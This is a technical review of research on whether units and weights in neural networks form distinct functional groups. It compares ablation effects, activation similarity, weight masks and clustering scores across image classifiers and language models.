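Meyes, Waubert de Puiseau and colleagues (2020), in *Under the Hood of Neural Networks*, compared activity with ablation effects in small image classifiers. They trained one network each on handwritten digits, handwritten Japanese characters and pictures of clothing, and recorded the activations on 9,984 test images. They then drew a map of the units with UMAP, an algorithm that places points with similar data close together on a plane. Units with similar responses therefore ended up near each other. Meyes and colleagues coloured the same map by the units' activity on a single image and by two other quantities, activational selectivity (AS) and ablation effect selectivity (AES):

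AS = (μ_max − μ_else) / (μ_max + μ_else)

AES = (Δ_max − Δ_else) / (Δ_max + Δ_else)

In the first formula, μ_max is the unit's average activation on the class that activates it most, and μ_else is its average activation over the other classes. A unit whose activation averages 3 on trousers and 1 on other clothes has an AS of (3 − 1)/(3 + 1) = 0.5. The second formula uses the change in each class's accuracy after the unit is removed, instead of the unit's activation.

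All three colourings of the clothing network varied between classes, but they did not match. The units most selective for a class were not always the most active on images of it. More than twice as many units were most selective for trousers as for pullovers, and almost three times as many had their most selective ablation effect on trousers as on pullovers. Removing some units even improved accuracy on pullovers. Meyes and colleagues concluded that neither the size nor the selectivity of a unit's activity, nor the effect of removing it, is enough by itself to show how important the unit is.

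The evidence for this is suggestive, but it rests on comparing coloured maps by eye. Meyes and colleagues did not cluster the ablation profiles or compute an agreement score between partitions. Every map positions units by their activations, so units whose removal causes similar damage would form a clear group only if they also responded alike.

Some of the mismatch could also come from measurement. Each class has about a thousand test images, so its accuracy changes in steps of about 0.1 percentage points, and removing one unit from these networks usually does little. Even removing 10% of a layer changed accuracy only marginally, which is why Meyes and colleagues removed half of a layer's units in their other experiments. The AES ignores the size of the effect, so a unit scores 1 whether its removal causes one more error on trousers or 300, provided nothing else changes. The maps are also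 finer-grained than the ablations. Their 17,280 points include each position of a channel separately, whereas ablating a channel removes all its positions at once.

The method of removal also depends on the network. Meyes and colleagues set a unit's incoming weights and bias to zero, which makes a ReLU unit's activation zero. The same operation would leave a softplus unit's activation at log 2, about 0.69, so cutting the outgoing weights was the better choice in Yang's networks, which use softplus units.

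### Removing several units together

Meyes and colleagues note that removing one unit at a time cannot show whether the unit matters by itself or as part of an important path. Single removals can also miss functions that other units take over. Removing units together helps with both problems, but there are usually too many possible sets to test them all. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) can test every subset of a group only because its groups are small. One group of nine neurons, spread over seven layers, deals with the plural ending -s. The study kept each of the group's 512 subsets in turn, removed the rest of the group, and measured how far the model's prediction moved from the original. A layer of 512 units has 2⁵¹² subsets, so for larger sets researchers have to choose in advance what to remove.

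Yang and colleagues chose neurons by their responses, while Han and colleagues chose them by the effect of removing them. Han and colleagues' sets for language tasks were the most selective. Removing the neurons for one language task lowered accuracy on other language tasks by 20.4%, and on tasks of other kinds by less than 0.5%. The models then made grammatical mistakes but could largely still reason. When the neurons for physical reasoning were removed, the models instead wrote well-formed sentences with wrong conclusions.

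Removing a group of units shows whether the network needs it, but not whether the group can do the task alone. *Multitask computation through dynamics in recurrent spiking neural networks* therefore tested each cluster both ways, first by cutting its outgoing weights and then by leaving it as the only active cluster. The same cluster could play quite different roles in the same task depending on which sense the stimulus came through. *Sparsity-driven emergence of functional modularity in multitask neural networks* applied the second test to sets of weights, keeping only those that scored as most important for a task. The networks stayed relatively accurate on that task and did worse on the others. Two different measures of importance gave consistent patterns.

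### Learning which weights a sub-task needs

Scoring parts one by one can miss those that matter only in combination. Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, used training to search for all the parts a function needs at once. They removed weights instead of units, arguing that a unit may do little more than pass information along while the weights do the computing. Two functions can use the same units but different weights.

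Their method freezes a trained network and learns a mask, a list of which weights to keep, for one sub-task. Each weight has a number l_i, and the logistic function σ turns this number into a probability of keeping the weight, which starts at 0.9. At every training step the method draws two random numbers U₁ and U₂ between 0 and 1 for each weight and computes

s_i = σ((l_i − log(log U₁ / log U₂)) / τ)

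where τ controls how sharply s_i moves towards 0 or 1. The weight stays if s_i is above 0.5, and otherwise it becomes zero. Rounding to a yes or no has no useful slope for training to follow, so the method uses the slope of s_i in its place. The numbers l_i then change to reduce the error on the sub-task plus a penalty, α Σ l_i, which pushes a weight out unless the sub-task needs it. At the end, the mask keeps every weight whose probability is above 0.5.

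The masks have to be all-or-nothing because intermediate values could rescale the weights and make the network compute something new. The analyst still chooses the sub-task and the penalty strength α, and a larger α gives a smaller mask.

Csordás and colleagues trained networks to add or multiply two numbers modulo 100, using the same inputs and outputs for both operations. The masks for addition and multiplication overlapped less in the hidden layers than in the input and output layers, so there was some specialization. They measured overlap as the number of weights in both masks divided by the number in either. Multiplication needed 3.8 times as many weights as addition, so this score could not exceed 1/3.8, or about 0.26, even if every addition weight also served multiplication. They therefore also divided the number of shared weights by the size of the smaller mask, which gives 1 in that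 case.

Csordás and colleagues also tested whether networks reuse weights. Each network had to compute a + b and c + d, again modulo 100, with separate inputs and outputs for each pair. One set of weights could in principle do both additions. The networks were an LSTM, which is a recurrent network with gates, and a feedforward network, which received one pair at a time so that it could share weights. The table shows the average accuracy in percent when only some of the weights were kept. Guessing would give 1%.

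| Weights kept | Feedforward, a + b | Feedforward, c + d | LSTM, a + b | LSTM, c + d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mask for a + b | 100 | 1 | 100 | 1 |
| All except the mask for a + b | 20 | 94 | 2 | 100 |
| Mask for c + d | 1 | 100 | 1 | 100 |
| All except the mask for c + d | 92 | 21 | 99 | 2 |

The networks had learned addition twice, in largely separate sets of weights. Across the two experiments, weight sharing depended more on whether the operations used the same inputs and outputs than on whether they were the same operation. In image classifiers, Csordás and colleagues also found sets of weights whose removal sharply lowered accuracy on a single class, although researchers usually think these networks share most of their features between classes.

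A mask on its own shows that some set of weights is enough for the sub-task, but a search over so many weights might put together a solution that the intact network does not use. The rows for "all except the mask" guard against this, since a + b fails once its weights are removed. That check gives a clear result only when the two sub-tasks use separate weights. If their masks overlap, removing one also removes part of the other, and the masks no longer divide the weights into groups.

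## Do units that respond alike also affect the output alike?

In small image classifiers, units that respond alike mostly do not affect the output alike. Meyes and colleagues compared activity with ablation effects by eye, on maps that positioned the units by their responses alone. Lange and colleagues clustered the units of each hidden layer several times, using measures of response for some clusterings and measures of effect for others, and scored how well the resulting groupings matched. The response-based groupings had little in common with the effect-based ones.

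The study measures effects by derivatives, meaning how much the output or loss changes when a unit's activation changes very slightly. It includes no ablation and no partition based on wiring. For some layers, however, the measures reduce to simple formulas in the weights, and these explain part of the disagreement.

### Four measures of similarity

Each measure gives a number S_ij for every pair of units i and j in a layer, and a larger number means a more similar pair. Two of the measures concern responses. Covariance shows whether the activations of two units vary together over K inputs:

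S_ij = |Σ_k (h_i(x_k) − h̄_i)(h_j(x_k) − h̄_j)| / (K − 1)

Here h_i(x_k) is unit i's activation on the k-th input, and h̄_i is its average. Input sensitivity shows whether the same small changes to an image would move both units. It uses the derivatives of the two activations with respect to each pixel x_p:

S_ij = |Σ_k Σ_p (∂h_i/∂x_p)(∂h_j/∂x_p)| / K

The other two measures concern effects. Output sensitivity shows whether small changes in the two units would move the same output scores y_c, of which there is one per class:

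S_ij = |Σ_k Σ_c (∂y_c/∂h_i)(∂y_c/∂h_j)| / K

The loss Hessian consists of second derivatives of the loss L with respect to the activations. Each entry is the rate at which unit i's influence on the loss changes as unit j's activation changes:

S_ij = |Σ_k ∂²L/∂h_i∂h_j| / K

Lange and colleagues also normalized each measure as S_ij / √(S_ii S_jj), giving eight measures in all. The normalized values lie between 0 and 1, and normalizing keeps a few highly variable units from dominating the result. Normalized covariance is the absolute correlation. All eight measures take absolute values, so two units with opposite responses or opposite effects count as similar.

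The four-unit network from the first section shows how the measures can differ. The table gives the normalized values when the two inputs vary independently. The loss Hessian depends on the choice of loss, so it has two columns.

| Pairs of units | Covariance | Input sensitivity | Output sensitivity | Hessian, squared error | Hessian, cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2, 3 and 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
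| 1 and 3, 2 and 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 and 4, 2 and 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Both response measures group the units as {1,2},{3,4}, while output sensitivity groups them as {1,3},{2,4}. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, turns the scores into class probabilities. With only two classes, these probabilities depend only on the difference y1 − y2. Every unit raises or lowers that difference, and taking the absolute value removes the direction, so the Hessian gives no groups. Output sensitivity and the Hessian can therefore disagree, even though both measure a unit's effect.

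### What the measures take from the weights

In the first hidden layer, the derivative of a ReLU unit's activation with respect to a pixel is the weight from that pixel when the unit is active, and 0 when it is not. The product of two units' derivatives counts only on inputs that activate both. If w_i is the list of unit i's incoming weights, input sensitivity is therefore

S_ij = |w_i · w_j| × (share of inputs on which both units are active)

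Let a_i be the share of inputs that activate unit i, and a_ij the share that activate both units. The normalized version is |cos(w_i, w_j)| × a_ij / √(a_i a_j), where cos(w_i, w_j) is the cosine between the two units' incoming weight vectors. Qian and colleagues use a similar wiring-based measure, but they make the weights positive first and ignore which inputs activate the units.

Covariance in the first layer also depends on the incoming weights, but it accounts for how the pixels vary. For two units that are active on every input, it equals |w_iᵀ C w_j|, where C is the covariance matrix of the pixels. A pixel that never changes has no effect on it, however large its weights.

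The last hidden layer gives the opposite picture. The output scores are weighted sums of its activations, so the derivative of score c with respect to unit i is simply the weight v_ci between them. Output sensitivity is

S_ij = |v_i · v_j|

This formula contains only outgoing weights, so a unit that is silent on every image can count as identical to a highly active one, even though ablating the silent unit would change nothing.

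With cross-entropy, the Hessian measure for units i and j in the last hidden layer is |v_iᵀ M v_j|, where v_i and v_j are the units' outgoing weights. M is the average over inputs of diag(p) − ppᵀ, where p is the list of class probabilities for an input. M gives more weight to classes that the network has trouble telling apart. So this measure also compares outgoing weights, but the inputs affect how much each class counts.

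Response and effect therefore differ partly because response depends on incoming weights and effect depends on outgoing weights. The formulas are more complicated in other layers, though. In a network with two hidden layers, the output's sensitivity to first-layer units depends on their outgoing weights, the next layer's weights, and which next-layer units are active. Which units are active depends partly on the inputs and the incoming weights.

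Rescaling a ReLU unit changes the weight graph but not the network's function or the normalized measures. Multiplying the unit's activation by c multiplies its unnormalized response similarities by c and divides its unnormalized effect similarities by c.

### The modularity score and its null model

To turn a table of similarities into a partition, Lange and colleagues treated it as a graph, set the diagonal to zero, and searched for the partition with the highest modularity score Q. Writing it group by group makes its meaning clearer:

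Q = Σ_g (e_g − a_g²)

Here e_g is the share of all similarity that lies between members of group g, and a_g is the share attached to its members, including their similarity to units outside the group. In the covariance column of the table above, all the similarity lies within {1,2} and {3,4}, and half is attached to each group, so Q = 1 − (1/4 + 1/4) = 0.5.

The term a_g² comes from the null model used for weight graphs, d_i d_j / 2m, with similarities in place of weights. *Finding community structure in networks using the eigenvectors of matrices* derives this formula by assuming that the expected value for a pair is a product f(d_i) f(d_j). Each unit's expected values must add up to its total d_i, so f must be proportional to d_i. All the expected values together must add up to 2m, which fixes the constant.

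In *Modularity and community structure in networks*, Newman argued that a good division has fewer links between groups than expected by chance. Simply minimizing those links isn't enough, because putting every node in one group leaves none. His algorithm subtracts the expected number of links between each pair of nodes from the actual number and finds the leading eigenvector of the resulting matrix. Nodes with positive values in that eigenvector go into one group and the rest into the other. The algorithm then tries to divide each group again, stopping when no split raises the modularity, Q. If even the first split doesn't raise Q, the network stays whole. The algorithm exactly recovered the two factions of a karate club from friendships recorded before the club split.

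Lange and colleagues started from this method, then repeatedly picked a random unit and reconsidered its group. They usually moved it to the group that gave the highest Q, but sometimes accepted a slightly lower value so that the search would not get stuck. Both stages improved the scores. The analyst does not set the number of groups, which was rarely above six in layers of 64 units.

This null model does not suit correlations well. Independent units would have an expected correlation of 0, but the null model gives higher expected values to members of larger groups. *Community detection for correlation matrices* (2013) gives an example with 1,000 time series in eight groups of 4 to 502 members, perfectly correlated within groups and uncorrelated between them. The expected correlation inside the largest group is about 0.75, so only 0.25 of the actual correlation of 1 counts as evidence that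 its members belong together. In the smallest group, almost all of it counts. If the groups were equal in size, the expected value would be the same everywhere and would not cause this problem. *Introduction to correlation networks* (2023) raises the same objection and describes a version of Q with a null model made for correlations.

Lange and colleagues acknowledge that the null model may not suit groups of similar units, which could make individual partitions less accurate. This is less likely to explain why grouping units by response differs from grouping them by effect on the output, because they used the same null model for both.

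### How well the partitions matched

In the preprint of their study, Lange and colleagues trained 270 networks on MNIST, nine for each of 30 settings. Each setting varied one of three things: the L2 penalty, the L1 penalty or the dropout rate. They discarded 21 networks with test accuracy below 80%, leaving 249, and repeated the analysis on 500 untrained networks. The journal version adds wider and deeper networks and uses 100 untrained networks for each architecture.

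| Experiment | Hidden layers | Settings | Networks per setting | Networks trained | In the preprint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 2 layers of 64 units | 30 | 9 | 270 | yes |
| Wide | 2 layers of 256 units | 15 | 3 | 45 | no |
| Deep | 5 layers of 64 units | 15 | 3 | 45 | no |

For each layer of each network, the eight partitions were compared in pairs using element-centric similarity. On average, the four response-based partitions matched each other well, and so did the four effect-based partitions. Response-based partitions matched effect-based partitions of the same layer poorly. The wide and deep networks showed the same division. Normalizing the measures made little difference on average, and the covariance and Hessian versions differed moderately from the two sensitivity versions.

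The results behind these averages varied with regularization. When it was weak, even the response measures agreed little with one another, and they came to agree strongly only as it increased. With a strong L1 penalty, the response-based partitions agreed moderately with the effect-based ones, but only when the effect measures were unnormalized. Since rescaling a unit changes the unnormalized measures, that agreement may partly reflect the sizes of the weights.

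Poor agreement between partitions need not mean that the similarities differ. A table can have several very different partitions with almost equally high Q, and the search may happen to return a different one for each measure. An anonymous reviewer pointed this out, and the journal version includes a test for it. If A and B are the similarity tables for two measures, and P_A and P_B are their best partitions, the test computes

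(Q(A, P_B) + Q(B, P_A)) / 2

In the four-unit network, each grouping scores 0.5 on its own table and −0.5 on the other, which is its transferred score. The transferred scores in the trained networks confirmed the overall pattern, so the gap is unlikely to come only from ties between partitions.

Untrained networks also showed the gap, as the formulas predict. Incoming and outgoing weights start as independent random numbers, so nothing links the two groupings. Training narrowed the gap slightly. The preprint describes this as a small weakening of the distinction, and the journal version as a weak increase in agreement.

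The effect measures largely agreed before training as well. The formulas probably explain why, at least for the last hidden layer and assuming a cross-entropy loss. An untrained network gives each of the ten digits a probability near 1/10, so the Hessian is roughly a tenth of the dot product of outgoing weights, after subtracting each unit's average outgoing weight. Output sensitivity is the same dot product without the subtraction. Their agreement therefore follows almost entirely from the formulas and is weak evidence about what the network has learned.

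The response measures, by contrast, came to agree only through training. One likely reason is that many pixels at the edge of MNIST images are always black. Their weights receive no gradient from the data, so they keep their random starting values unless a penalty shrinks them. These weights affect input sensitivity but not activations, so they don't affect covariance. This would also explain why agreement grew with L2 and L1 regularization, although Lange and colleagues did not test this explanation.

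### Four failed predictions

Before running the experiments, Lange and colleagues wrote down four predictions, all of which turned out to be wrong to some degree.

| Prediction | Result |
|---|---|
| Dropout lowers Q, because it spreads each function over many units | Dropout raised Q more than either penalty did |
| An L2 penalty hardly changes Q, because it does not favour any particular set of axes | An L2 penalty raised Q |
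| An L1 penalty raises Q, because it leaves few connections between sub-networks | The effect was surprisingly weak in the basic networks |
| All the similarity measures give broadly consistent results | Response and effect measures gave different groups |

The L1 prediction held a little better in the wide networks, where a stronger penalty raised Q for the effect measures. But the result was fragile, because a slightly larger penalty made the networks much less accurate.

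Dropout had its largest effect on the response measures. The number of groups hardly changed, so Q must have risen because the contrast between groups became sharper. Lange and colleagues concluded that dropout makes units behave like near-copies, so when one is switched off, another can supply similar information to the next layer. They suggest this may also explain why Filan found that dropout makes the weights more clusterable. A higher Q here means more redundancy, not that the network has divided its task into parts.

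Other studies, using different measures, support the idea that dropout produces redundancy. Proca, Rosas and colleagues (2022), in *Synergistic information supports modality integration and flexible learning in neural networks*, trained networks with two hidden layers of ten units to copy one of two inputs or to compute exclusive-or (whether the two inputs differ). They measured how much of the information about the next layer was available from either of two units alone. Dropout increased this shared information in the hidden layers for both tasks. Copying networks trained with dropout also kept working until more than half of their units had been removed, even though the units removed first were those whose information depended most on being combined with that of other units.

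The near-copies can also be visible in the wiring. *Implicit regularization of dropout* (2022) describes a tanh network with one hidden layer trained to imitate a network with a single hidden unit. With dropout, the incoming weights of all its units pointed in only two directions, which did not happen without dropout.

The effect seems to depend on how much spare capacity a network has. In wide networks, dropout still raised Q, but its advantage over the two penalties was much smaller. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) found a similar pattern in small networks trained on three parity tasks (deciding whether a set of bits contains an odd number of ones). Dropout reduced the effective number of features, meaning the number of distinct things the units represent, by up to half, but it had less effect in larger networks. The paper proposes that redundant copies use up capacity and leave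 room for fewer features.

It is less clear whether units that respond alike also affect the output alike. Dropout raised Q less for the effect measures than for the response measures. In the deep networks, its influence was greatest in the early layers for response measures and in the later layers for effect measures.

### How far the result extends

All the networks in the study were fully connected, with at most 256 units per layer and at most five hidden layers, and all of them classified handwritten digits. This task may not have sub-tasks that a network could usefully assign to different groups of units. The gap between the two kinds of grouping persisted in the wide and deep networks, but the study didn't test other kinds of data. Lange and colleagues consider it plausible that the groupings would match better in larger models and on more structured tasks. They also used only one clustering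 objective and clustered each layer separately.

Derivatives also describe only small changes around the observed activations, whereas ablation can change a unit's activation by a large amount. In the last hidden layer, the damage from setting a unit to zero depends on its activation as well as its outgoing weights. Grouping units by the effects of ablation could therefore give clusters closer to the response-based ones than grouping by output sensitivity does, or further from them, depending on the network.

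*Neural Sculpting* (2023) clusters the units in each layer of a sparse network by which later units reuse them, on the hypothesis that units serving the same sub-function feed similar units. It considers only outgoing connections. *Emergence of Functionally Differentiated Structures via Mutual Information Minimization*, the study of recurrent networks described earlier, separately scores how differently two groups of units respond to inputs and how differently they relate to the output channels. The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) classifies the gradient-based versions of Lange and colleagues' score as hybrids because they combine what the units represent with what the network does.

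Work that explains single neurons makes the same distinction. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) treats which inputs activate a neuron and how its activation changes the output as separate problems that may need different explanations. It tests only explanations of the inputs. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (2025) compares the directions of a neuron's incoming and outgoing weights in language models. For example, a neuron might detect a mention of Ireland and add information about Dublin. Another neuron that detects Ireland could add something quite different, but grouping by response would still put the two together.

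## Do the groups found in the weights do distinct jobs?

When researchers cluster the weights of an image classifier, more of the groups matter to its accuracy than expected by chance, but very few serve particular classes of image. Most of the evidence comes from one research group. In *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021) clustered the same networks once by their weights and once by the correlations between activations, then compared both kinds of cluster with random groups of units. They did not measure how much the two clusterings overlap. Filan's thesis discusses the same experiments more fully.

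### Importance and coherence

Hod and colleagues call a network locally specialized if its parts can be described as performing comprehensible sub-tasks. Judging this directly would require a person to inspect every group, so they tested two other properties instead. They call a group important if removing it hurts performance, and coherent if its units respond to the same features of the input. Groups would have both properties in an ideal modular network, where every sub-task is necessary and only one group performs it, and that group does nothing else.

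They used Filan's weight graph, whose edges are absolute weights. For the other graph, they linked every pair of units, including pairs in distant layers, by the squared Spearman correlation (the correlation between ranks) of their pre-ReLU activations. Squaring discards the correlation's sign. They then applied spectral clustering to each graph, both to the whole network at once and to each layer with its neighbours. This gave four partitions per network, with 16 clusters for the smaller networks and 32 for the largest.

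They split every cluster that spanned several layers into one piece per layer and tested the pieces, because layers at different depths represent different things. In the weight graph of a fully connected network, each piece consists of units that connect to similar parts of the neighbouring layers. Below, "cluster" means one of these pieces.

Hod and colleagues compared each cluster with 19 random groups of the same size from the same layer, using four measures:

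- Importance is the fall in test accuracy after all weights into and out of the cluster become zero.
- Class range is the largest fall in accuracy for any class minus the smallest. A cluster that serves only a few classes should have a large range.
- Visualization score is the total activation, ignoring sign, that the cluster's units reach on an image optimized to excite them. A high score suggests that the units respond to related features.
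- Output entropy is the network's uncertainty about the class of that optimized image. Low entropy suggests that the cluster is tied to one class.

The Fisher statistic is one of two numbers that summarize the results for all the clusters in a network. Each cluster is ranked among its 19 random groups and given a value p, from 0.025 for first place and 0.075 for second up to 0.975 for last. The statistic is the average of −log p, which is about 0.98 for clusters that are no better than random. First place contributes 3.69 and last place only 0.025, so a few clusters that rank first can outweigh many that rank last. If half the clusters came first and the other half last, the Fisher statistic would be 1.86.

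The effect measure describes the typical cluster instead. If x is a cluster's score and μ is the average score of its random groups, it is the average over clusters of

2x / (x + μ)

The result lies between 0 and 2, and a cluster that equals the random average scores 1. A cluster that does 50% more damage than the random average scores 1.2. Random groups, however, do not average exactly 1. Suppose removing a random group lowers accuracy by two points half the time and has no effect otherwise, so that μ = 1. Random groups would score 4/3 half the time and 0 the other half, for an average of 0.67. An effect measure somewhat below 1 is therefore compatible with clusters being as important as random groups, while a value above 1 is fairly strong evidence that they are more important.

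### Clusters against random groups

Hod and colleagues tested small fully connected and convolutional networks on MNIST, and a VGG network with 13 convolutional layers on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. They trained five copies of each. They also tested VGG-16, VGG-19 and ResNet-18 networks that others had trained on ImageNet. The table shows the Fisher statistic for importance, with the effect measure in brackets.

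| Network | Weights, whole network | Weights, by layer | Correlations, whole network | Correlations, by layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 2.13 (1.12) | 2.05 (1.06) | 1.46 (0.88) | 1.69 (0.93) |
| Convolutional, MNIST | 1.29 (0.84) | 1.10 (0.81) | 1.73 (1.08) | 1.46 (0.94) |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | 1.50 (0.68) | 1.15 (0.81) | 1.40 (0.93) | 1.56 (0.96) |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 2.54 (1.21) | 2.15 (1.17) | 1.89 (1.13) | 1.66 (1.06) |
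| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 1.42 (0.93) | 1.29 (0.97) | 1.30 (0.98) | 1.31 (0.98) |

All the Fisher statistics except one (1.10) were significantly above chance after a correction for multiple tests. Only VGG-16 had all four effect measures clearly above 1. So in most of the networks, clustering found some unusually important groups, but the typical cluster was about as important as a random group.

Hod and colleagues do not report how many clusters failed to beat all 19 of their random groups, but the formula gives a minimum. If a share f of the clusters beat all 19, the Fisher statistic is at least 3.69f + 0.025(1 − f), because even a cluster in last place adds 0.025. For the highest value in the table, 2.54, f can be at most 69%, so at least 31% of the clusters failed. For the lowest significant value, 1.15, at least 69% failed. The real shares are probably higher, because these minimums are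 reached only if every cluster that did not come first came last.

The results for coherence depended on the measure. The next table gives the visualization scores in the same form.

| Network | Weights, whole network | Weights, by layer | Correlations, whole network | Correlations, by layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 1.32 (1.00) | 1.21 (1.02) | 1.34 (1.02) | 1.36 (1.03) |
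| Convolutional, MNIST | 1.10 (1.00) | 1.02 (1.00) | 1.09 (0.93) | 1.05 (0.93) |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | 1.46 (0.87) | 1.00 (1.01) | 2.34 (1.33) | 2.67 (1.38) |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 1.72 (1.04) | 1.90 (1.08) | 1.82 (1.07) | 1.85 (1.06) |
| VGG-19, ImageNet | 1.91 (1.06) | 2.23 (1.10) | 1.87 (1.05) | 2.01 (1.08) |

Fifteen of these 20 statistics were significant, including all of those from the ImageNet networks. Most of the effects were small. In VGG-16 and VGG-19, an optimized image excited the typical cluster roughly 10% to 20% more than it excited a random group.

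The two measures tied to classes gave much weaker results. Class range was significant in only two of 20 conditions, both weight-based clusterings of the CIFAR-10 network, and output entropy in four of 20. In VGG-16, removing a cluster damaged the classes more evenly than removing a random group did. The drops in accuracy for each class form an ablation profile, so this is the closest the study comes to comparing wiring-based clusters with an effect-based grouping, and it found little connection between them. Filan calls this a negative result, in some tension with the view that neurons learn high-level, human-comprehensible features, since some such features should matter more for some classes than for others. A network might still divide its work in ways that serve every class, for example by having one group detect textures and another detect outlines.

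In one example, the groups do have recognizably distinct jobs. Hod and colleagues trained fully connected networks to add two digits shown side by side in one image, then clustered the first-layer units. With each of the four clustering methods they used, almost all the clusters responded mainly to one half of the image, and random groups were less selective. The two halves vary independently in this task, which makes it easier to divide than ordinary image classification.

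The choice of 16 clusters mattered little on CIFAR-10. With 8, 12 and 16 clusters, the whole-network weight clustering had Fisher statistics for importance of 1.85, 1.63 and 1.50, while the layer-by-layer version had values between 1.03 and 1.15, close to chance.

In their 2022 follow-up, Casper and colleagues present the method as a general pipeline. The 2021 results support their description of image classifiers as locally specialized in the sense that some clusters are more important or coherent than random groups, but not the stronger claim that a network divides into parts with one job each.

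### Comparing the two kinds of cluster

Hod and colleagues found no clear difference between clusters from weights and clusters from correlations. This surprised them because they had thought the weight-based method, which never runs the network, might do worse. Averaged over the ten conditions for each method, the Fisher statistic for importance is 1.66 for weight clusters and 1.55 for correlation clusters. For the visualization score, the averages are 1.49 and 1.74, respectively. The correlation clusters' advantage on the visualization score comes mostly from the CIFAR-10 network. It also results partly from how the clusters are formed, since units that rise and fall together are easier to excite with a single image.

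Some clusters might pass these tests because they consist of near-copies of the same unit. Removing all the copies at once removes whatever they do, and a single image can excite all of them. Hod and colleagues give two reasons to think this does not explain everything. Clustering by correlation should find copies better than clustering by weights, but its clusters were not reliably more important or coherent. Hod and colleagues also trained CIFAR-10 networks without dropout or L2 regularization, both of which should encourage redundancy, and still found important clusters.

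The second argument works better for the correlation clusters. Without regularization, their Fisher statistics for importance rose from 1.40 to 1.48 (whole network) and from 1.56 to 1.76 (by layer). Those of the weight clusters fell from 1.50 to 1.27 (whole network) and from 1.15 to 0.94 (by layer), and 0.94 is no better than chance. The effect measures rose for all four partitions. The study's visualization results for these networks can't resolve the question because they are almost identical to the ablation results, which looks like a copying error.

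Two partitions can get similar scores and still group the units very differently. Suppose a layer of 256 units contains 16 real modules of 16 units each. One method recovers a random half of every module and fills the rest of each group with leftover units at random. A second method does the same with a different random half. Every group then contains at least eight units from a single module, while a random group of 16 would contain about one unit from any given module, so both partitions should do well in tests against random groups. On average, each partition has an adjusted Rand index of 0.23 with the real modules, but the two partitions have an index of only 0.055 with each other.

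The Fisher statistics don't show whether the two partitions in Hod and colleagues' networks agree this little or are almost identical. Finding out would require an agreement score between the partitions, which Hod and colleagues did not compute.

### Branches in vision networks

Some vision networks split a layer into branches, which are sequences of layers that cannot exchange information until they rejoin. The designer assigns units to branches, but the units learn their functions during training. AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, had two branches in its first two layers so that it could run on two processors. After training, the first layer had black-and-white edge detectors on one branch and colour detectors on the other.

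Voss, Goh and colleagues (2021), in *Branch Specialization*, report that this division reappears when AlexNet is retrained, when other networks have their first layers split in two, and when the training images show places instead of objects. They found similar patterns deeper in InceptionV1, a network with nine blocks of four parallel branches:

| Layer | Feature | Units of this kind in the 5×5 branch | Size of the branch | Probability by chance |
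|---|---|---|---|---|
| mixed3a | Black-and-white against colour | 9 of 9 | 32 of 256 units | below 1 in 10⁸ |
| mixed3b | Curves and related shapes | 30 of 30 | 96 of 480 units | below 1 in 10²⁰ |

These probabilities were calculated as if the categories had been fixed in advance, but Voss and colleagues noticed the patterns while browsing the units. Even so, searching through thousands of possible patterns would not make such small probabilities likely by chance. A more serious concern is that the 5×5 branches have larger filters than their neighbours, which might suit them to certain features. Voss and colleagues reply that the two layers are adjacent and contain similar features, yet one 5×5 branch specializes in colour and the other in curves. The evidence was much weaker in AlexNet's later layers, where they saw dozens of small clusters but could not rule out noise.

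Voss and colleagues' finding about layers without branches is more relevant to wiring-based clustering. They applied singular value decomposition to the absolute weights between the first two layers of InceptionV1. This method breaks a table of numbers into simple patterns, ordered from strongest to weakest, and each pattern has a score for every unit in both layers. First-layer units with similar scores tend to connect to similar second-layer units. The strongest pattern separated colour units from black-and-white ones, and the second seemed to separate fine detail from coarse. They then trained a network with four branches in its first layer, and the branches divided roughly by both colour and detail.

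Here the wiring agrees with the responses. A first-layer unit's incoming weights from the image's red, green and blue values determine whether it responds to colour, while its score in this analysis comes from its outgoing weights. Units that detect similar things therefore send their output to similar places, at least for this broad distinction. The response-based and effect-based groupings of Lange and colleagues matched poorly, but their networks classified grey digits, where this distinction cannot arise. Voss and colleagues report plots, not a partition or an agreement score, and tentatively label the patterns "color?" and "frequency?".

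### Parts of language models

For language models, researchers have mostly based groups on effects or activity instead of weights. Bhandari, Chen and Gao (2025), in *Unraveling the cognitive patterns of Large Language Models through module communities*, grouped the parts they call modules in three related models, Llama, Llama-Chat and Vicuna. They pruned each model to see which modules mattered for which multiple-choice datasets. They also recorded which skills each dataset requires, and which broad cognitive function, such as memory or language, each skill belongs to. They linked modules to skills through the datasets, used these links to build one network of modules and another of skills, and divided both into communities with the Louvain algorithm, which searches for groups with a high modularity score.

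Three results bear on whether these communities do distinct jobs:

- Each community of modules had its own distribution of skills. Chi-squared tests gave p-values below 0.05 for every model, pruning method and level of pruning.
- The communities of skills did not match the human categories of cognitive function, and the adjusted Rand index did not improve under any pruning method.
- Fine-tuning only the modules in the community that matched a set of datasets changed the weights most, but gave no clear gain in accuracy over fine-tuning the same number of random modules. Fine-tuning all the modules gave the highest accuracy.

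The first result is weaker than it looks. Shared skills link the modules, so communities built from those links should differ in their skills. The second result compares skills grouped by the effects of pruning with skills grouped by human labels, so it involves neither weight clusters nor activation clusters. Han and colleagues clustered tasks instead of skills and found a much closer match with human categories. They worked with individual neurons, whereas Bhandari and colleagues pruned much larger parts of the model, which may mix several skills.

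The fine-tuning experiment is the most direct test of whether the communities are useful, and they failed it. They may still have specialized roles, since training can teach a community something it did not do before.

Xu (2026), in *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads*, tested response-based clusters by ablation. An attention head is a part of a language model that selects which earlier words to draw information from. For each of 2,000 inputs, Xu recorded whether each head concentrated its attention more than usual. Xu then estimated how strongly each head's state depended on every other head's and grouped the heads by spectral clustering on those dependencies. Finally, Xu removed one cluster and compared the damage with that from removing each of five random sets of heads of the same size.

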